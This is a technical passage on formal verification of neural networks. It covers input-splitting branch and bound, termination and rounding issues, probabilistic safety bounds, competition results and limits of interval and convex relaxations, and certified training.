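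On harder problems, the search may finish only with the additional work. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove that neural controllers keep simulated machines stable, with a limit of three days per task. The running times come from the α,β-CROWN Team at UIUC's conference slides, *Clip and Verify*. For a cart balancing a pole, the search took 1,602 seconds without trimming, 484 with trimming, and 142 with both trimming and tighter bounds on hidden neurons. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the search timed out without trimming, but took 209,504 seconds with trimming and 78,818 with both. Over a larger region of the drone's states, only the search with both finished, in 104,614 seconds.

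### Bounding thousands of cells at once

Cells don't depend on one another, so a program can bound many in parallel. ReluVal did this on the eight cores of an ordinary processor. α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor, which has thousands of simpler units that perform the same arithmetic on different numbers. It bounds each batch of cells with one set of large matrix operations per layer. It can then choose a cut for each undecided cell by multiplying slopes and widths it already has. The table's ACAS Xu run without trimming averaged about 39 microseconds per cell.

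When each cell takes little time to check, a cleverer cut has to save more cells to be worthwhile. It shortens the search only if it reduces the number of cells by a larger factor than it increases the time per cell. On the controller benchmark, trimming and tightening reduced the number of cells by a factor of 27 and made each cell take about 20 times as long, so the total time fell by about a quarter. On the computer-systems benchmark, they halved the number of cells but made each take almost four times as long, so the total time almost doubled.

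Batch processing also works best with calculations that are the same for every cell. General linear programming solvers fit this pattern poorly, which is a disadvantage for shadow prices and hyperplane cuts. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their sorting method with a commercial solver on a hard ACAS Xu problem, each round took 2.47 seconds instead of 0.0028, even though they stopped the solver after 10 iterations. The limits were about equally accurate.

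Batches help less at the start of a search, when there are too few cells to fill them. If no cell can be pruned, a search that starts from one cell needs 14 rounds of halving to produce more than 10,000 cells. Until then, each round takes about the same time whether it has ten cells or a thousand, so a better cut saves time mainly by reducing the number of rounds.

Bounding a full batch of cells in parallel gives only a limited advantage, because the number of cells can double with every round. A processor that bounds 10,000 cells in the time it takes to bound one can offset the doubling from about 13 extra rounds. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, that is an average of fewer than three cuts per input. For an image with 784 inputs, 13 rounds can cut at most 13 of any one cell's inputs, leaving at least 771 at full width.

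## When the search ends and what its guarantee covers

A search that keeps halving cells could go on forever, depending on how the bounds tighten as the cells shrink and whether the smallest margin is exactly zero.

### Why the search usually ends

When interval bounds are computed on a cell whose longest side is w, each neuron's range is at most as wide as the widest range entering it times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A ReLU never widens a range. The range for the margin is therefore at most K × w wide, where K is the Lipschitz constant computed earlier as the product of the layers' limits. For the max(x, y) network, K is 4. Since the range contains the margin of every input in the cell, the cell bound is at most K × w below any of those margins.

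The proof that the search ends has three steps.

1. The cells shrink. If the search always halves the longest side and the network has d inputs, then d cuts reduce the longest side to half its length or less. After enough rounds, w is as small as we like in every remaining cell.
2. Suppose the smallest margin in the region is m, and m is positive. In any cell with K × w below m, the bound is at least m − K × w, which is positive, so the search prunes the cell. No cell survives below that width, and the search returns "safe".
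3. Suppose instead that some input has a negative margin, −s. The search never prunes the cell containing it, because a valid bound there is at most −s. Once K × w is below s, the margin at the cell's centre is at most −s + K × w, which is negative. Testing the centre then gives a counterexample.

For max(x, y) and the property "below 1.2", m is 0.2, so the search is guaranteed to prune every square narrower than 0.05. Quartering produces such squares after five rounds. The interval search finished after three rounds because its bounds were tighter than this worst case.

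The same argument works for any bound whose gap to the true margins shrinks to zero as the cell shrinks. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) call such bounds convergent and prove that CROWN's linear bounds are convergent too.

The guarantee also depends on the rule for choosing cuts, because a rule that never cuts one of the inputs can leave the cells too wide. Boetius and colleagues use one rule that computes a quick interval bound for each possible cut and picks the most promising cut. This rule worked best in their tests, but their proof does not cover it. The proof does cover a version that halves the cell's longest side at every k-th cut, and that version performed about as well.

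The search must also reach every cell eventually. If it always takes the newest cell first, it can work forever on a part of the region where the smallest margin is exactly zero and never return to an older cell that contains a counterexample. Searching level by level avoids this.

### When the smallest margin is exactly zero

The max(x, y) network satisfies the property "at most 1", but its output equals 1 wherever x or y is 1. The minimum of the margin, 1 − max(x, y), is therefore zero. Because the property allows an output of 1, we count a margin of zero as safe here and let the search prune a cell when the lower bound on its margin is zero or more.

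The square of side h in the top right corner covers x and y between 1 − h and 1. As for every square along the top edge, the interval bound on the output is the highest y plus the width. This gives 1 + h, which is above 1 however small h is. The search can never prune this square or find a counterexample in it, because none exists, so it never ends. The linear bound is 1 + h/2, which halves the excess but does not remove it.

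The strict property "below 1" can also keep the search from ending. An output of exactly 1 is a counterexample, but it occurs only on the edges of the region, and the centre of a cell never lies on an edge. Testing the corners of cells would find it immediately, but would not help if the margin were ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x), which is zero only at x = 1/3. Repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1 produces only fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so no corner or centre ever equals 1/3.

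A trained network's smallest margin is unlikely to be exactly zero, but a very small margin causes almost the same difficulty. To prove that max(x, y) stays below 1.000001, the interval search needs squares narrower than a millionth, which takes 20 rounds and about 2 million bounds in the last round alone.

One remedy is a tolerance, ε. The search prunes a cell if its bound is at least −ε, but still reports a counterexample only if it finds a negative margin. This settles every cell with K × w below ε. If such a cell can't be pruned, its bound is below −ε, so the margin at its centre is below −ε + K × w, which is negative, and the centre is a counterexample. The search therefore always ends, whatever order it checks the cells in, with either a counterexample or a proof that the margin is nowhere below −ε. If the smallest margin lies between −ε and 0, both answers are correct and the search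 may return either. With ε = 0.001, ten rounds prove that max(x, y) never exceeds 1.001.

Boetius and colleagues suggest moving the threshold the other way, so that the margin must be at least ε. A proof of this stricter property also proves the original one, but a safe network can fail it. If we tighten "at most 1" to "at most 0.999", the search can return an input with an output such as 0.9995, which does not violate the original property.

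A second remedy is to stop cutting at a minimum cell size. The program then reports the remaining cells as undecided, and its proof covers the rest of the region without tolerance. Breuel's matching program with interval arithmetic stops this way, and if two poses still have overlapping score ranges at that size, it returns both because the arithmetic is not precise enough to show which is better. In a verifier, the worst bound among the undecided cells also gives a weaker guarantee for the whole region. For example, after ten rounds on max(x, y), the output is at most 1 outside the undecided squares and at most 1 + 1/1,024 inside them.

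Neuron splits avoid this problem. With n unstable ReLU neurons, there are at most 2^n on-off combinations, and the network is linear in each one, so a linear program can find its smallest margin exactly. For max(x, y), two cases are enough. This argument requires a network made of finitely many linear pieces, which excludes sigmoids, and splits that fix each neuron's on-off state exactly. DCut's slanted cuts rely on approximate formulas for neurons in deeper layers, and Hjort and Rezine say that termination is not guaranteed in general.

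Input splitting is therefore complete in a limited sense. With exact arithmetic, convergent bounds, cuts that shrink every side and an order that reaches every cell, it gives the correct answer in finite time unless the smallest margin is exactly zero. With a tolerance of ε, it always ends, but it proves a property weaker by ε. In their overview of ordinary verification, Boetius and colleagues call halving with interval bounds complete without mentioning the zero-margin exception, although their theorem on probabilities excludes the corresponding case.

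### What an unfinished search has proved

If the search runs out of time, the cells it pruned are still proved robust. These cells do not overlap, so their total volume divided by the region's volume is the share of the region proved robust.

When the interval search tries to prove that max(x, y) is at most 1, it can never prune the squares along the top edge, but it prunes all the others. It has proved 1/2 of the region after one round, 3/4 after two and 99.9% after ten, when 1,024 squares remain. With symbolic intervals, only the corner square remains after each round, and after ten rounds that square covers less than a millionth of the region.

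A proved share of 99.9% is useful if inputs are spread randomly and evenly over the region. It gives little protection from an adversary, who can choose an input in the remaining 0.1%. If inputs are random but some are more likely than others, the proved share should weight each cell by its probability instead of its volume.

Boetius and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for bounding the probability that a network behaves safely. For each cell, their program computes a lower and an upper limit on the margin. If the lower limit is zero or more, the whole cell is safe, and the program adds the cell's probability to a running total of safe inputs. If the upper limit is negative, the whole cell is unsafe, and its probability goes into a second total. At any moment,

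safe total ≤ probability of a safe output ≤ 1 − unsafe total.

The program then splits the undecided cells with the highest probability, since deciding those would narrow the gap most. It needs a formula for the probability of a cell, and many common distributions have one. The input range can be infinite at the start, because repeated splits leave less and less probability in the infinite part.

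The two limits converge to the true probability if a margin of exactly zero has probability zero. A single input with a zero margin doesn't prevent this. In the max(x, y) example with evenly distributed inputs, the lower limit rises towards 100% without reaching it, so the search can prove "safe with probability at least 99.99%", or any other threshold below 100%, but never "at least 100%". Boetius and colleagues exclude cases like this, where the true probability exactly equals the required one, from their completeness theorem.

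The program was tested on ACAS Xu networks with a property that some of them violate. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. An ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample, but this program bounds the share of the region that violates the property. The table shows these bounds and the exact share computed by an earlier program, ProVe_SLR.

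| | Network N4,3 | Network N4,9 | Network N5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Limits after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Limits after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact share | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time to compute the exact share | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

A statistical method, ε-ProVe, took 20 to 65 seconds to compute upper limits that hold with 99.9% confidence. After 10 seconds, the branch-and-bound program had a tighter upper limit on two of the three networks, and its limits hold with certainty.

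Some properties compare several probabilities. A fairness rule might require a lending network to approve disadvantaged applicants at least 0.8 times as often as advantaged ones. Suppose the search has shown that the approval rate is between 40% and 44% for disadvantaged applicants and between 45% and 48% for advantaged ones. The ratio is then at least 40/48, or about 0.83, so the search can stop without computing either rate exactly.

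### Rounding errors in the bounds

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, and Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in their method. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Rounding errors can make a computed lower bound slightly higher than the true smallest margin. If the true margin is just below zero and the computed bound is just above it, the verifier prunes a cell that contains a counterexample.

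Outward rounding prevents this. After every operation on a range, Breuel's program replaces the lower limit with the next smaller number that the computer can represent and the upper limit with the next larger one. The correctly rounded result of a single operation is never off by more than that, so the range always contains the exact result. Breuel expected a better interval library to remove most of the slowdown this causes.

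Outward rounding also affects when the search ends. Once the cells are tiny, the ranges stop shrinking because rounding keeps their endpoints apart. A floating-point search may therefore fail to decide margins very close to zero, as well as a margin of exactly zero.

Some verifiers pass part of the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which represent each neuron's on-off state as a variable that must be 0 or 1. These solvers usually work in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits the resulting rounding errors to make a verifier declare it safe when it is not. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity also ran the attack on newer verifiers. The attack succeeded against three that use some form of optimization (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly), but against none of the tested verifiers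 that rely on carefully rounded bound propagation. Careful rounding therefore ensures that the computed bounds hold for the exact network.

### The deployed network is not the exact network

Outward rounding keeps a proof valid for the network as a mathematical function. The deployed program makes its own rounding errors, so its output can differ from that function's. An attack by Jia and Rinard, also from 2021, used this difference. According to Szász and colleagues, the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network compute with different precision.

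Szász and colleagues show that the order of additions can matter even at the same precision. They planted a neuron in a classifier of handwritten digits that adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. In 64-bit arithmetic, this order gives 512, which is exact. If a computer starts with 2^53 instead, each 1 is too small to change the total, and the result is 0, which makes the network give wrong answers.

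A verifier that adds the numbers in the original order gets the range [512, 512], even with outward rounding, because no step needs rounding. This range is correct for the exact network but does not contain the 0 that another computer may produce. If the verifier adds 2^53 first, outward rounding widens the range at every step, and the final range is [0, 1,024], which covers both results.

The order of additions varies in real software because graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the grouping can depend on the software library or on how many images are processed together. When PyTorch ran one of the planted networks on a graphics processor, the network classified 0.11% of test images correctly with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten at a time.

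Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a part of α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed both the neuron with 512 ones and another that detects whether the network runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. All of them caught an easier order-dependent neuron because their usual ranges happened to cover its bad output. The neuron with 512 ones did not cause wrong answers in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but a sound verifier should have covered that possibility.

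These attacks require someone to plant the weights. In an honestly trained network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter only where the margin is close to zero. But Szász and colleagues cite work in which changing the order of operations was enough to make a network misclassify inputs.

If the deployed program always adds in the same known order, interval bounds computed with that order and the program's precision and rounding cover its output. Otherwise, a verifier could widen each sum by the largest error that any order can cause. Textbook error analysis limits this error to about (n − 1) × u × S for n numbers whose absolute values add up to S, where u is 2^−53 in 64-bit arithmetic. For the planted neuron, the limit is about 1,026, which is enough for the range to include 0. Widening the sums this way loosens the bounds at every neuron.

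Rounding can also make a counterexample disputable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The competition scored the tools twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10^−6. Under the looser rule, the wrong answers recorded for the verifier CORA rose from 2 to 20, and those for NeuralSAT rose from 5 to 17.

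*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tolerance in the checker is risky because it changes the problem. One verifier can correctly prove the original property while another submits a counterexample that is valid only for the relaxed one. The competition's new rules require the input to lie exactly in the region and recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10^−4, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organizers do not count the result against a verifier that answered "safe". These rules make the scoring reproducible, though a borderline input may still produce a different output on other computers.

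### Bugs and proof certificates

A verifier with correct mathematics and careful rounding can still give wrong answers because of a programming error. The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench exposed such errors in three verifiers, but Zhou and colleagues note that the benchmark needs maintenance because a stronger attack may find the planted inputs. A verifier could then return them without its proof method being tested. Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, converts 100 random 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks. Half of the problems have a solution and half do not, so the benchmark can catch both false counterexamples and false proofs.

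In the main track of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 problems, Ladner and colleagues recorded 1 incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no incorrect results recorded. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its record is encouraging, but passing tests doesn't prove that a tool has no bugs, and nobody knows the right answer to many of the competition's problems.

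Users can also check each answer instead of trusting the program. An "unsafe" answer already comes with a counterexample they can check, but for a "safe" answer the verifier would have to output a proof certificate that a separate, simpler program can check.

For a search over input cells, such a certificate could list the pruned cells, along with the slopes of the lines used at each unstable neuron if the bounds are linear. The checker confirms that the cells cover the region and recomputes each bound. It does not rely on the code that chooses cuts or optimizes slopes, so bugs in that code cannot make it accept a false proof. In the max(x, y) example, it would check 22 squares with interval bounds to confirm that the output stays below 1.2. Because every floating-point weight is a fraction, the checker could also use exact arithmetic, which would remove rounding errors from the proof. The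 main drawback is that a hard problem can produce a very long list of cells.

As of November 2026, the competition does not require certificates for "safe" answers. Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal and cite a growing body of research on producing them, starting with Isac and colleagues in 2022. Such a certificate would guard against bugs in the search and rounding errors in the bounds. It would also have to describe the arithmetic of the deployed program, including the order of its additions, to cover the planted neurons of Szász and colleagues.

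## Why bounds loosen with depth and how many cells that costs

On the max(x, y) network, which has only one hidden layer, the interval bound is too high by at most the width of the square. In a deeper network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. The search therefore needs smaller cells, and how many it needs depends on how loose the bounds are and how many inputs the network has.

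### How fast intervals widen

The growth is easiest to calculate for random weights, which a network has before training. Suppose every layer has n neurons, the biases are zero, and each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common choice for ReLU networks. The interval width changes in two steps from one layer to the next.

1. The width of a neuron's range is the sum of the n widths entering it, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A weight's absolute value averages √(2/π) × √(2/n) = 2/√(πn). Adding n such terms makes the range 2√(n/π) times as wide, on average, as the ranges entering it.
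2. The ReLU halves the width on average. Reversing the signs of a neuron's weights turns its range [l, u] into [−u, −l], which is equally likely. After the ReLU, the widths of these two ranges add up to u − l.

Each layer after the first therefore multiplies the average width by

√(n/π).

For n = 100, each layer after the first multiplies the width by 5.6, so five such layers multiply it by about 5,700. The first layer has a different factor because no ReLU comes before it.

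The true range hardly grows if the cell is so small that no neuron switches on or off within it. The network is then linear on the cell, and a neuron's range depends only on its slopes with respect to the inputs. Each slope is a weighted sum of the previous layer's slopes over the neurons that are on, about half of them. These terms have random signs and partly cancel. The average squared slope is multiplied by n/2 × 2/n = 1 at each layer, so it stays the same. After five such layers, the interval is therefore thousands of times wider than the true range.

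Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, derived the same factor. They also averaged it over 100 random draws of the weights for layers with 27 to 32,768 inputs per neuron, and got 102 for the largest layer. They proposed starting with smaller weights, with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor 1. This keeps the interval widths manageable during training, but the true range shrinks by a factor of √(n/π) at every layer, so the intervals are just as loose relative to it.

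Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) study that relative looseness in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They define tightness as the width of the true range divided by the width of the interval. For random networks with two layers of weights and a wide ReLU layer of n neurons between them, their formula gives a tightness of approximately √(π/n), the reciprocal of the factor above. For deeper networks without ReLUs, they prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth. Their proof takes the layers in pairs, so its guarantee is weaker than the layer-by-layer estimate. With six layers of weights and a width of 100, the proof guarantees that the intervals are at least 500 times too wide, while the layer-by-layer estimate without ReLUs is about 32,000 times.

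These are averages over random weights, and training could change them, so Mao and colleagues also measured tightness in trained image classifiers, using cells too small for any neuron to switch on or off. In a four-layer network trained only with ordinary adversarial training, the true range was between 0.1% and 0.7% of the interval's width, depending on the strength of the attacks, which means the intervals were more than a hundred times too wide.

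### Where linear bounds lose accuracy

Interval arithmetic takes the absolute value of each layer's weights before multiplying the layers together, so opposing effects can't cancel. A linear bound multiplies the layers first and takes absolute values only at the inputs. If every neuron stays either on or off throughout a cell, the linear bound gives the exact output range at any depth.

The linear relaxation loses accuracy at unstable neurons. If a neuron's input ranges from l to u, the gap between the relaxation's upper line and the ReLU is largest at an input of 0, where it equals u|l|/(u + |l|). A wider range does not always mean a larger gap. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with the range [−2, 18] to one with the range [−4, 4]. The first range is more than twice as wide,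 but its largest gap is 1.8, compared with 2 for the second. At an input of 8, the first neuron's gap is 1.

The errors also add up from layer to layer. For example, suppose a network finds the largest of several numbers between 0 and 1 by computing the maximum of the first two as before, then the maximum of that result and the third number, and so on. The computed upper limit rises with each step, even though the true output never exceeds 1.

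| Numbers compared | Interval upper limit | Linear upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.55 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.83 |

The first comparison gives a linear upper limit of 1.5, which is 0.5 too high. Part of that error carries over into the next result. The error also widens the input range of the next unstable neuron from [−1, 1] to [−1.5, 1], which raises that neuron's upper line. If the current limit is U, the next comparison adds 1/(1 + U). The linear limit therefore keeps rising with each comparison, though more slowly than the interval limit.

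Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that each unstable neuron makes the bounds less accurate, and that loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones. They warn that this can be a problem for very deep networks. Wider ranges also contain 0 more often, so a verifier may treat a neuron as unstable when it is actually always on or always off.

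### From loose bounds to numbers of cells

Suppose that each input runs from 0 to 1 and the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere. Suppose also that the bound on a cell can be too low by up to 10 times the cell's half-width. The number 10 is the bound constant, and a looser method has a larger one. To be sure of pruning a cell, the search needs a half-width below 0.01, so the cells must be about 0.02 wide. A uniform grid then needs 50 cells per input. With d inputs, a margin of m and a bound constant of C, the number of cells is about

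(C/2m)^d.

For five inputs, this is 50^5, or about 3 × 10^8. For the 784 pixels of a small image, it is 50^784, or about 10^1332.

The number of cells depends on both the looseness of the bounds and the number of inputs. With five inputs, doubling the bound constant multiplies the number of cells by 32. If adding a layer of 100 neurons loosens the bounds by a factor of 5.6, as the interval estimate suggests, the number of cells grows by a factor of about 5,700.

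The region around an image is usually much smaller than the full range of pixel values. In this example, one cell is enough for a region with a half-width of 0.009, but a half-width of 0.015 requires cutting each pixel's range in two, which makes 2^784 cells.

The number of coordinates was already a problem in matching. *Accelerating Globally Optimal Consensus Maximization in Geometric Vision* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) sped up searches over camera and object positions by leaving one coordinate out of the cells. For each cell of the other coordinates, the program finds the best value of the missing one by sorting intervals. Each bound takes longer to compute, but there are fewer cells and the bounds are tighter. On problems with one to four coordinates, the search was typically 2 to 100 times faster, and sometimes more than 300 times faster. ReluVal benefits similarly from inputs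 it never has to split.

### Why cells pile up where the margin is small

Branch and bound makes small cells only where the margin is small, so it needs fewer cells than a uniform grid, which uses the same small cells everywhere. To see how many fewer, suppose there are five inputs and the margin is 0.1 at the centre of the region, rising by 1 for each unit of distance from it, where distance is the largest difference in any one input. Suppose also that the bound on each cell is too low by exactly 10 times the cell's half-width, and that the search halves undecided cells along all five inputs at once.

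| Width of the cells | Cells bounded | Cells left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 32 | 32 |
| 1/4 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1/8 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| 1/16 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 |
| 1/32 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 1/64 | 32,768 | 0 |

The search computes about 2.2 million bounds, compared with 312 million for the uniform grid. It prunes nothing until the cells are 1/16 wide, much like Breuel's matching program in its early rounds. It then discards 97% of the region in one round.

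The remaining cells surround the point where the margin is smallest. If the smallest margin were much closer to zero, the search would need more rounds. Each round would leave up to 10 undecided cells along each of the five inputs, or 100,000 in total, and halving those cells along every input would produce 3.2 million smaller cells to bound. With ten inputs, up to 10 billion cells would remain after each round. In general, a search over d inputs leaves roughly (C/s)^d cells per round, where s is how fast the margin rises away from its minimum. Adaptive search handles a small margin much better than a grid does, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

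Researchers in global optimization call this pile-up the cluster problem. Du and Kearfott analysed it in 1994, and Wechsung, Schaber and Barton did so again in 2014. They mainly studied smooth functions, which are almost flat near a minimum. For these functions, each halving of the cells leaves more undecided cells unless the bound's error shrinks with the square of the cell's width. Even then, whether the cells pile up can depend on the constant multiplying the square.

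A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its margin often rises linearly from its minimum, as in the example. The margin can also be smallest along a whole edge or face, as in the max(x, y) network, and the undecided cells then cluster along that entire edge or face.

Linear bounds are exact in cells with no unstable neurons, so they avoid much of this work. But the smallest margin of a ReLU network occurs at a corner of one of its linear pieces, and unless this corner is also a corner of the region, at least one neuron switches there. The cells around the minimum therefore tend to contain unstable neurons, so the bounds are often loose in the cells where tight bounds are most necessary for the proof.

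### Limits that no weights or relaxation can avoid

Some networks are easier to bound than others that compute the same function, but choosing better weights cannot always solve the problem. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The output should be negative around the outer points and positive around the middle one. Each point's box may extend almost halfway to its neighbour.

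A network that is correct on all these boxes must output exactly 0 at −1 and 1, where it changes sign. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, there is a box strictly between them whose interval bound includes that output. So some box strictly between −1 and 1 has an interval bound that includes 0, even though the network's output is positive throughout the box. Interval bounds cannot prove the network correct on that box, whatever the network's weights, width or depth.

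This limit applies only to boxes that come arbitrarily close to the halfway points. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved earlier that, for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function to within that tolerance and has interval bounds accurate to within the same tolerance on every box. Networks with one hidden layer are more restricted. Mirman and colleagues require the network to output exactly 1 and −1 alternately at points spaced 2 apart. With boxes of half-width 0.1 around 25 or more points, interval bounds cannot prove any one-hidden-layer network correct on all the boxes, although networks that are correct on all of them exist.

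These theorems concern proofs that use a single bound per box, so a search can still prove the property by cutting the box.

Salman and colleagues studied the corresponding limit for linear bounds. All the fast methods of the time enclosed each neuron separately, so none could be tighter than the triangle around each ReLU. To find out how tight the triangle could be in practice, they solved a linear program for every bound on every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those of an ordinary linear bound and an exact solver. The table shows the share of handwritten digits that a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons misclassifies, with or without an allowed change.

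| Training | Half-width | Share with a known error | Upper limit, exact solver | Upper limit, best triangle bound | Upper limit, fast linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Against a linear bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver had an hour per problem and often ran out of time on the first two networks, so their true error lies between its two limits. For both networks, the best triangle bound is only about 10 percentage points better than the fast bound and still far above the exact solver's limit. Salman and colleagues called this the convex relaxation barrier. A relaxation is a set that contains every output the network can produce, and it is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

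*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this barrier with a tighter relaxation that still treats neurons one at a time, and a fast algorithm based on it gives better results than any method limited to the triangle. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that every ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has some box on which the triangle bound is not exact. By contrast, any convex function of a single input made of finitely many straight pieces has a network that the triangle bounds exactly.

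Bounding several neurons together can fix the max(x, y) example, so it might seem that bounding enough of them would always work. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it does not. They give a small network in which two neurons receive inputs x and y, both between −1 and 1:

u = ReLU(−x − 1.5y − 0.5),

v = ReLU(−x + 1.5y − 0.5).

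The later layers compute |u − 1| + |v − 1|. The pair (u, v) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but u and v cannot both be 1, and the smallest possible output is 1. Any convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. Even a relaxation that covers all the neurons in a layer jointly therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

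Cutting the input square at y = −1/3 and y = 1/3 removes the error in this example, because no cell contains both inputs that put the pair near (2, 0) and inputs that put it near (0, 2). The best possible bound of this kind is then exactly 1 on all three cells.

A relaxation that considers several layers together still fails on some networks unless it covers all the layers. The proof inserts layers that pass their inputs on unchanged until the relaxation can no longer connect the two important parts of the network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev conclude that a verifier that always reaches an answer can use such relaxations only as one step in a method such as branch and bound. They also prove that if the search splits on neurons and requires exact bounds, considering whole layers together never needs more subproblems in the worst case than considering neurons separately, and on some networks it needs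 exponentially fewer. However, each subproblem takes longer to bound, and the proof doesn't account for that time.

Another approach replaces linear constraints with quadratic ones. A ReLU's output h is at least 0, at least its input z, and equal to one of the two, so h(h − z) = 0. *(DNN)^2* (2026) explains that linear relaxations can only approximate this equation. Semidefinite relaxations can represent products of variables, and they balance accuracy against computation. An exact convex formulation also exists, but solving it is as hard as solving the original problem.

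### Training networks that are easy to bound

Training can make bounds much tighter. For the third network in Salman and colleagues' table, the best triangle bound was less than 3 percentage points above the exact result because training had adjusted the weights to improve a linear bound.

This approach is called certified training. For each training image, the program computes bounds over the region around it and adjusts the weights to reduce the largest loss that the bounds allow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent leading methods are based on interval bounds. These are the loosest bounds, but they work best because tighter ones make the training problem harder to optimize, as Jovanović and colleagues found.

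Training with intervals works partly by preventing effects from cancelling. In a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU between them, an interval bound is exact if, for each input and output, the effects along all paths between them have the same sign. In a 2023 study of interval training, Mao and colleagues show how restrictive this condition is. If the network has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, its overall effect is a table of 10,000 numbers, but when no weight is zero, only 199 of their signs can be chosen freely. A network with tight intervals can therefore represent fewer functions, which reduces its accuracy.

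Interval training also favours neurons that are always off, because they add no error to the bounds. Shi and colleagues found that this can leave too many neurons unused. They reduced the problem by rescaling each layer's inputs and adding a penalty during training when too few neurons were on.

The next table shows the trade-off Mao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. All the networks have the same four-layer design. Tightness is the true range as a share of the interval, and "proved" is the share of test images for which a verifier proved that the network stays correct over the whole region. The SABR method applies interval bounds only to a small box around an input found by an attack.

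| Training | Half-width | Correct on original images | Tightness | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.1% | not reported |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 18.2% | 57.7% |
| Full intervals | 2/255 | 63.0% | 80.3% | 51.3% |
| Attacks only | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.7% | not reported |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 95.0% | 31.2% |
| Full intervals | 8/255 | 42.2% | 97.7% | 31.0% |

Full interval training gives the tightest intervals but the lowest accuracy. At the smaller half-width, it also leads to fewer proofs than SABR, because the verifier can prove robustness only for images the network classifies correctly. A verifier that uses tighter bounds and splits on neurons doesn't need the intervals to be nearly exact.

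With larger networks, the best results in the same study were somewhat higher. At a half-width of 2/255, a network classified 79.9% of the original images correctly, and the verifier proved 63.3% robust. At 8/255, the figures were 51.6% and 35.0%. Mirman and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best ordinary classifiers were more than 95% accurate, so certified training at the larger half-width lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. The share of images proved robust at that half-width had barely changed since 2021, when Shi and colleagues also reached 35.0%. The loss of accuracy is much smaller on handwritten digits, where a network classified 99.0% of the originals correctly at a half-width of 0.1, and the verifier proved 98.3% robust.

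Newer methods are designed to recover some of the lost accuracy. For example, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains a network using a teacher network that withstands attacks but may be hard to verify.

Mao and colleagues trained networks with between 3 and 13 layers using full intervals and measured the share of training images that interval bounds could prove robust. That share was highest with 7 layers and fell as they added more. Widening the 7-layer network, up to 16 times the usual width, kept increasing the share, though by less each time. This fits the estimate for random weights, in which extra width loosens the intervals much more slowly than extra depth.

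Certified training doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network, such as the ACAS Xu prototype, because they must work with the weights it already has.

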